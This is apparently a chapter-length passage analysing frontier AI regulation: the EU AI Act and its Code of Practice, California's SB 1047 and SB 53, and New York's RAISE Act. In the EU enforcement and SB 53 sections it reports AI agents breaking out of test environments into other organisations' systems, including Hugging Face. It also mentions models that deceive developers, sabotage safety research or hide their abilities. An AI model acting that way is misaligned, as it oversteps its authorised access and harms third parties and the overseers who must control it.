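A president can issue an order without a vote in Congress, so Biden could act within a year of ChatGPT's release, and Trump could sign a new text twelve days after rejecting the old one. The next president can revoke an order just as easily. Biden's reporting duty had no other legal support, so it ended with his order. If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation, the new administration would at least have needed a formal process to repeal it.

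The parts that lasted had somebody else to maintain them. NIST employed the testers, and companies had reason to continue because government experts could find dangers they might miss. Trump's officials dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name but kept the institute because they could use it for national security. Its future still depends largely on the administration in power, since no law establishes it or guarantees that it may publish its findings. In May 2026, bills to give it a permanent legal basis were still waiting in Congress.

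The threshold of 10^26 operations is more secure now that it is in state law, which California copied it into in 2025. A president can't repeal a state law by signing an order, although Trump tried to discourage states from passing such laws with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

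## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

Any change to the EU's AI Act must be proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and agreed by both the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. No European leader can therefore repeal it by signing an order. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the Act for the first time, postponing many of its rules but leaving its duties for frontier models unchanged. Those duties were added late and were not in the Commission's first draft.

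### A law about uses of AI

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the proposal borrowed from product safety law. It would ban some practices and make suppliers of riskier systems show that they met certain standards. The rules for a system depended mainly on its purpose, so software that sorted job applications or assessed borrowers would count as "high-risk".

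This approach suited general-purpose models badly, because their developers don't know how customers will use them. Legislators could regulate only the customers' products, or also put duties on the developer, the only one able to test a model before customers build it into thousands of products. Much of the later dispute was about this choice.

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and left most questions about general-purpose AI for later rules. The Parliament settled its position in June 2023, according to the timeline in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). It wanted to impose duties on the developers of all foundation models. Its lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In April 2023, both had joined other members in promising rules for very powerful AI in response to the Future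 of Life Institute's pause letter.

### The dispute of November 2023

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so its officials negotiated with the Parliament for the member governments. They proposed two tiers of foundation models, with stricter duties only for the upper one. According to The Decoder, the upper tier in an early version covered models with more than 45 million users. EU law uses the same threshold to put extra duties on online platforms. Opponents warned that smaller services could be just as risky.

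On 24 October the two sides seemed close to agreeing on tiers. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) noted that the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and that the stricter duties would fall mostly on companies from outside Europe. Then France and Germany objected. At a technical meeting on 10 November they asked the Spanish to withdraw the approach, and the Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as he left the room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

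Eight days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, and rejected both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and the two tiers. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits and how they tested it. An official body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. Governments might introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and further study supported doing so.

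Fortune (2023) traced this position to two young companies. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had funded. Mistral, its French counterpart, had put Cédric O, a co-founder and President Macron's former digital minister, in charge of its lobbying. Macron openly pressed for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

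The large American companies had made a similar case through their trade associations. In late September fifteen associations, led by CCIA Europe (whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta), urged negotiators to regulate high-risk applications and "not … the underlying technology as such". Seven weeks later the three governments wrote that the Act regulates the application of AI and "not the technology as such". The similar wording suggests that the associations may have influenced the governments, but the governments could also have taken the distinction from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which was based on it.

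The Future of Life Institute campaigned on the other side, and had been asking the EU to cover general-purpose systems since 2021. It is unclear how much its campaign changed, because by November the Parliament already wanted binding rules and its negotiators needed governments' agreement more than further arguments. Critics of the three governments also blamed industry. Innovation Origins' *Battle over AI regulation in EU* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, complained of the technology lobby's influence on the talks.

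### What each side gave up

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, after a session that ran over three days.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models |
| Stricter tier for the most powerful | No | No | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" |
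| Where the details go | Mostly in the law | Codes of conduct | A code of practice that companies may use to show compliance |
| Open-source models | Covered | Covered by model cards | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, starting a year after the duties |

The two-tier design came from the Spanish compromise, and neither the Parliament's June text nor the three governments' paper had included it. The final Act also replaced the number of users with the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

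Few models were above that threshold in 2023. Llama 2, Meta's best downloadable model that year, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. Mistral's first model had a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2, so the company could expect to avoid the stricter duties for some time.

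France, Germany and Italy gave way on the main principle by accepting tiers, legal duties and fines. In return they got a threshold that spared their own companies at first, a code for the details, an exemption that suited Mistral's open models, and a year in which the duties applied without penalties. The Parliament gave up its uniform rules, and may have given up more elsewhere. Tudorache had said that the dispute over models was linked to those over who would enforce the Act and police use of facial recognition, and that negotiators had to solve all three together. The Parliament had wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, but the final Act allows police to use it in limited cases. The published texts can't show whether that concession was part of the deal on models.

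### The duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give necessary information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
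- protect the model and the computers that hold it

These duties depend on the model, regardless of how it is used. OpenAI has the four further duties even if no customer uses its models for anything high-risk. Separate rules cover high-risk uses, and they may apply to a company selling hiring software even if it uses a small model. The Act doesn't require a company to get a licence or official approval before releasing a model.

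### How the Code of Practice turned duties into steps

Two companies could both claim to "assess and reduce" risks while doing very different amounts of work. During the November dispute, Benifei had suggested leaving some details out of the law for the AI Office to settle later. The office gave that task to independent experts in four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, contributed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article.

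Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the July 2023 white paper that defined frontier AI for regulators, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Haas thought experts' influence lasts once they gain official positions, and both men now held temporary ones.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the performance indicators, which would have measured how well companies were keeping their commitments, and strengthened the commitments on reporting. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final code has ten. The drafters merged several, so the lower number doesn't by itself show that the code became weaker. Losing the indicators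 matters more, because outsiders could have used them to compare companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the main steps for a developer:

1. **Framework.** The company writes a safety framework. It finishes this within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office gets a full copy within five business days.
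2. **Tiers.** The framework defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not reached, and estimates when they will reach it.
3. **Tests.** The company works out how its model could cause harm, tests it, and gives independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards.
4. **Decision.** The company goes ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for tests that miss something. Otherwise it restricts the model, withdraws it or adds safeguards, and assesses it again.
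5. **Report.** Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards.
6. **Incidents.** The company reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, as short as two days for those that affect critical infrastructure.

The drafters took much of this from the companies' own safety frameworks. Step 4 is a version of the promise to pause. Companies still write their own standards for acceptable risk, as they did at Seoul, but each now has to justify its standard to a regulator that reads the whole framework. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so step 4 still applied to it after it dropped its own pause promise in February 2026.

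The drafters also chose four risks that every company must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that this sidelines discrimination and environmental damage. A company must consider such risks when it draws up its initial list, but it may then decide that they need no further work. The Act's introduction gives discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk, so the code is narrower than the law on this point.

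### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatories:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright chapter an overreach. Both companies must still obey the law and show by other means that they comply. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

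The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which explains much of the support. Signing also commits some companies to little. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company with no systemic-risk model may sign the safety chapter, so the signatures of Mistral and Aleph Alpha don't show that the strictest duties applied to them. Still, both companies accepted the kind of rules their governments had tried to keep out of the law.

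### Ideas or bargaining

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero calls the Act a "realpolitik compromise" in the subtitle of *The AI Act* (2025), which is a fair description of the December 2023 deal. Neither the Parliament nor the three governments got the text they had proposed, and several of its exceptions match what one party or another had asked for. I can find no sign that France or Germany had changed its mind about the danger by then.

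Experts' ideas had more influence on what the parties were bargaining over. The best evidence is the change from counting users to measuring computation. The number of users indicates how widely harm could spread, but the researchers worried about what a model can do, and computation is a rough guide to that. The July white paper and Biden's October order had both used computation, but the EU chose a lower threshold, so its negotiators did not simply copy the earlier figure.

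Persuasion explains more of the code than bargaining does. Experts drafted it, and the risks it requires developers to address are close to the AI safety community's own list. But the large developers were already testing for most of those risks, so they had little reason to object. Bargaining therefore seems to better explain which companies have duties and when, while persuasion seems to better explain what the most advanced developers have to do.

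### What the omnibus postponed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to simplify EU technology law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready. Industry and member governments had also complained. Talks on the AI part, in which Benifei again negotiated for the Parliament, broke down at one point in 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

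| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

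The frontier duties, which the Commission had not thought of in 2021, are therefore in force well before the high-risk rules it designed the Act around. This is probably partly because the frontier duties fall on a handful of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect manufacturers across Europe. Developers of frontier models also had a finished code to follow, so they could not argue that they lacked guidance on how to comply.

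The duties have also outlasted some of their sponsors' time in office. Since the deal, Europeans have elected a new Parliament, Tudorache has left Parliament, and Henna Virkkunen has replaced Thierry Breton as the commissioner responsible for technology.

### The first use of the new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

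The office sent its first requests for information within the month. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday, and describes two sets of questions. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of informal talks with the office and, a year after the duties began, had not met one of the simplest, publishing a summary of their training data.

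That summer's break-ins gave the office a harder case. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

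In October Virkkunen called a meeting of the Act's scientific panel, which advises the office. The panel's members include Bengio, and its chair is the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, how many had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

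In *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias that the companies had been sending incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission a complete picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. If so, fines can't ensure that every incident is reported, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

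It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that it does, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply to the test phase, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

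The Act's wording partly supports the Commission. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. A company could reply that it never meant to test anything in the real world and that Article 55 cannot apply to a model the Act exempts, so the courts may have to decide.

The AI Office may not have enough staff for many disputes like this one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. The most demanding duties also depend on what companies declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that Pour Demain and other groups sent to European leaders in November. The letter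 asked for the means to check those declarations, for instance on computation and test results.

OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the latest questions by 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still studying their replies. It has not yet fined a developer of a general-purpose model, recalled a model or found a breach of the frontier duties. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a penalty could lead to a dispute with Washington as well as a court case.

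## State laws in California and New York

Congress has passed no law like the EU's rules for frontier models, so the closest American equivalents are state laws. California's legislature approved two frontier AI bills, both by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Because the author, the governor and most of the opponents were the same, the differences between the bills show fairly precisely what Wiener gave up to get a law.

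### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, lists three sponsors: Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; Economic Security California Action; and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

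The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to do the following:

1. Before training, secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause or help to cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
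3. Keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
4. Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish the report, with sensitive parts removed.
5. Tell the state's attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours.

The third duty went further than any company's framework. Companies set their own limits under the Seoul commitments, but SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

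Wiener argued that his bill only put into law what the largest companies had already promised. That was true of the safety protocols, but not of the audits or the attorney general's power to sue. Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. ThePrint reported that by August, Google and Meta had written to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI had said that regulation should come from the federal government.

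### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener rewrote much of the bill on 15 August to reduce this opposition. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports his acknowledgement that many of the changes answered concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The most important were these:

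- **Penalties.** The state could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- **Standard of conduct.** Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text had asked for "reasonable assurance". Courts already use reasonable care in negligence cases, where it means the care a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Regulator.** A planned Frontier Model Division disappeared. An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a board of nine members.
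- **Modified models.** Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting another company's model had no duties.
- **False statements.** A developer that misreported its compliance no longer risked prosecution for perjury.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Companies would now have to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the new division, and the state would set binding rules for auditors.

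The changes led Anthropic to lean in favor of the bill. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and it thought 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting incidents.

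Most of the other opponents did not change their position. On the day of the amendments, eight California Democrats in Congress told Newsom that they would support a veto if the bill passed in its existing form, according to Pluribus News. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter but said that "substantial problems" remained. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for a veto that week, calling the requirements premature. Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters for this opposition, saying they had been slow to take concerns about unnecessary burdens seriously.

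### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate then passed it by 29 to 9, and it needed only Newsom's signature.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky, although smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public "a false sense of security".

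This is a serious argument against compute thresholds, but it seems unlikely to have decided the veto. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. Like SB 1047, it makes no distinction between a model used in a hospital and one used to write poems. Newsom had also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. SB 53 was much less demanding of those companies, so concern for the industry is the more convincing reason for the veto.

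### The working group and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a working group on frontier models. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that companies disclose more about their risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept independent evaluation. The report compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and hidden it. Frontier developers likewise know the most about the dangers of their products.

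Wiener had begun SB 53 that January. After the report came out, he expanded the bill to include much of its advice, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. He then narrowed the bill in early September. According to the official analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a dozen cuts were made to address opponents' concerns. One removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and another reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

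This is how the law that Newsom signed, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), compares with the bill he vetoed:

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one of the company's own design |
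| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown must be possible before training starts | No duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
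| Large data centres | Check customers who could be training a covered model | No duty |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency makes rules | A state department advises the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million for each violation |

For a model that barely met the $100 million minimum, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million and later ones of up to $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to it, which earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day.

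SB 53 allows a fine whenever a large developer breaks its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. In this respect it is tougher than SB 1047, which, after the August amendments, allowed a fine only when a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company.

### What made the second bill passable

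The concessions were for the governor and the companies, because there had always been enough votes in the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047.

Anthropic now supported the bill outright. In its letter to the legislature, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and other frontier developers already followed. A company that already published a safety framework had little new to do and could expect less careful rivals to face the same rules. The trade associations were still unhappy, but several had moved to opposing the bill unless it was amended.

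Newsom's own working group gave him an expert basis for a law. He and the legislature followed its advice on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. The experts also wanted independent evaluation, which the companies found more burdensome, but the law only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, not to use any. Because Newsom and the legislature followed only part of the advice, it looks less like the experts persuaded them.

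The experts had warned against using a company's size to decide whether it is covered, since a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. Three business associations cited this warning against Wiener's revenue test. He kept the test but raised the limit from $100 million to $500 million, which spared more young companies and left the biggest ones covered.

In 2024 Anthropic thought that requiring transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as more liability for catastrophes. SB 53 later added fines for companies that violate their own commitments, but it created no new liability for companies whose commitments are too weak.

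### How a company's own framework becomes binding

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer has five main obligations:

1. It publishes a framework explaining how it handles ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally.
2. It follows that framework. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played.
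3. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
4. It gives safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and does not punish them for going to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.
5. It pays up to $1 million for each violation if the attorney general sues and wins.

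Developers below the revenue limit also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Deception by a model is the only category that requires no actual harm. It counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

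OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no one is known to have been injured. The company would therefore have had to report the attack only if it met the test for deception. SB 1047 would probably have covered it, because its definition included a model doing something no user had asked for that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims under older law, unfair competition and public nuisance.

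Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Annual summaries, without company names, are due from 2027, so for now outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported.

### Weakening the framework first

A company can largely avoid SB 53's constraints by rewriting its framework before the framework interferes with its plans. The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. After a significant change, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either.

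Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. When Anthropic supported the bill the year before, it argued that without such a law companies would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The law did not remove that pressure, although it made any retreat public.

A company that breaks a promise in its framework has still violated the law if it later deletes the promise. The 30-day period may leave a gap, because a company could change its framework, release a model under the new version and announce the change weeks later. But the report it has to publish with the model would probably reveal the change. The company also can't make materially false statements about whether it is following its framework. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, European officials will also read the new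 version.

SB 53 therefore does much more to make companies follow their published frameworks than to stop them from changing the wording. This is still better than a purely voluntary framework, which a company could quietly ignore while leaving it on its website.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards its framework required for such a model. The safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

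In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's defence that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests suggested the model lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

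The critics did not accept this. Calvin, who had moved to Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. Both organisations had supported SB 53 and had an interest in seeing it enforced, but anyone can compare the framework with the safety report.

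OpenAI's admission of ambiguity helps it only partly, because SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith and with good reason but has no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might protect what it said about the release, but not the release itself. The case also shows why companies may prefer vague frameworks, since a court can't easily find that a company broke an unclear promise.

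Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and Rob Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the office had been preparing for such cases and planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The accusation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

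### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 53, it required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents, but it was stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million.

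Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the text to follow California's closely and spent months negotiating changes. She signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it in the next session, as New York allows. The agreed version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, adopted California's revenue limit of $500 million, and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. California has no such office.

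The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to comply with it. In November 2025, the act led a political group called Leading the Future to choose Bores, then running for Congress, as the first candidate it would spend money to defeat. The group's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who later signed the White House accord. It had started that August with more than $100 million in commitments for races across the country.

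The group did not exist when the legislature passed the bill, so its money can't have influenced that vote. The money may have made Hochul more cautious during the negotiations, but SB 53 alone can explain the changes she obtained, because it gave her a finished compromise to copy. The spending probably matters more as a warning to legislators elsewhere who are considering similar bills.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Connecticut partly followed it in May 2026 by adopting protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

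### Attempts to override the states

Companies often complain that they can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and many Republicans in Washington want a single federal policy instead. Congress can impose one, because a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
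| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar provision for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | President Trump's order against state AI laws | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |

The states' opposition was bipartisan. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that 36 attorneys general signed a letter against the provision in the defence bill. Bonta had also opposed the earlier ban, arguing that only the states could respond quickly enough to such a fast-moving technology.

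Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order could not override state laws itself, so it also asked for a draft law for Congress that would. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later.

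A court challenge can do more damage to a state law than an order can, because it can stop the state from enforcing a law that is still on the books. In Colorado, Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block the state's AI law, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge barred the state from penalising alleged violations until the court had ruled on that request. Colorado replaced the law with a much lighter one, and Faegre Drinker's briefing of June 2026 reported that enforcement was still on hold. A challenge to SB 53 would raise different questions, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, while Colorado's law regulated how they use AI.

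SB 53 was still in force in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that Newsom criticised Trump at the end of September for the lack of comprehensive federal rules. Attempts in Congress to override state laws have failed so far, but a majority in both houses could still override SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single bill, if the president signed it.

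### The auditing laws of September 2026

The summer's break-ins made regulation politically easier in California. In late August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to add new rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September OpenAI dropped its opposition to four other AI bills.

On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on auditing. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Gizmodo reports that the bill creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards. Organisations can apply for the state's approval as independent verifiers. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors to register with the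 state.

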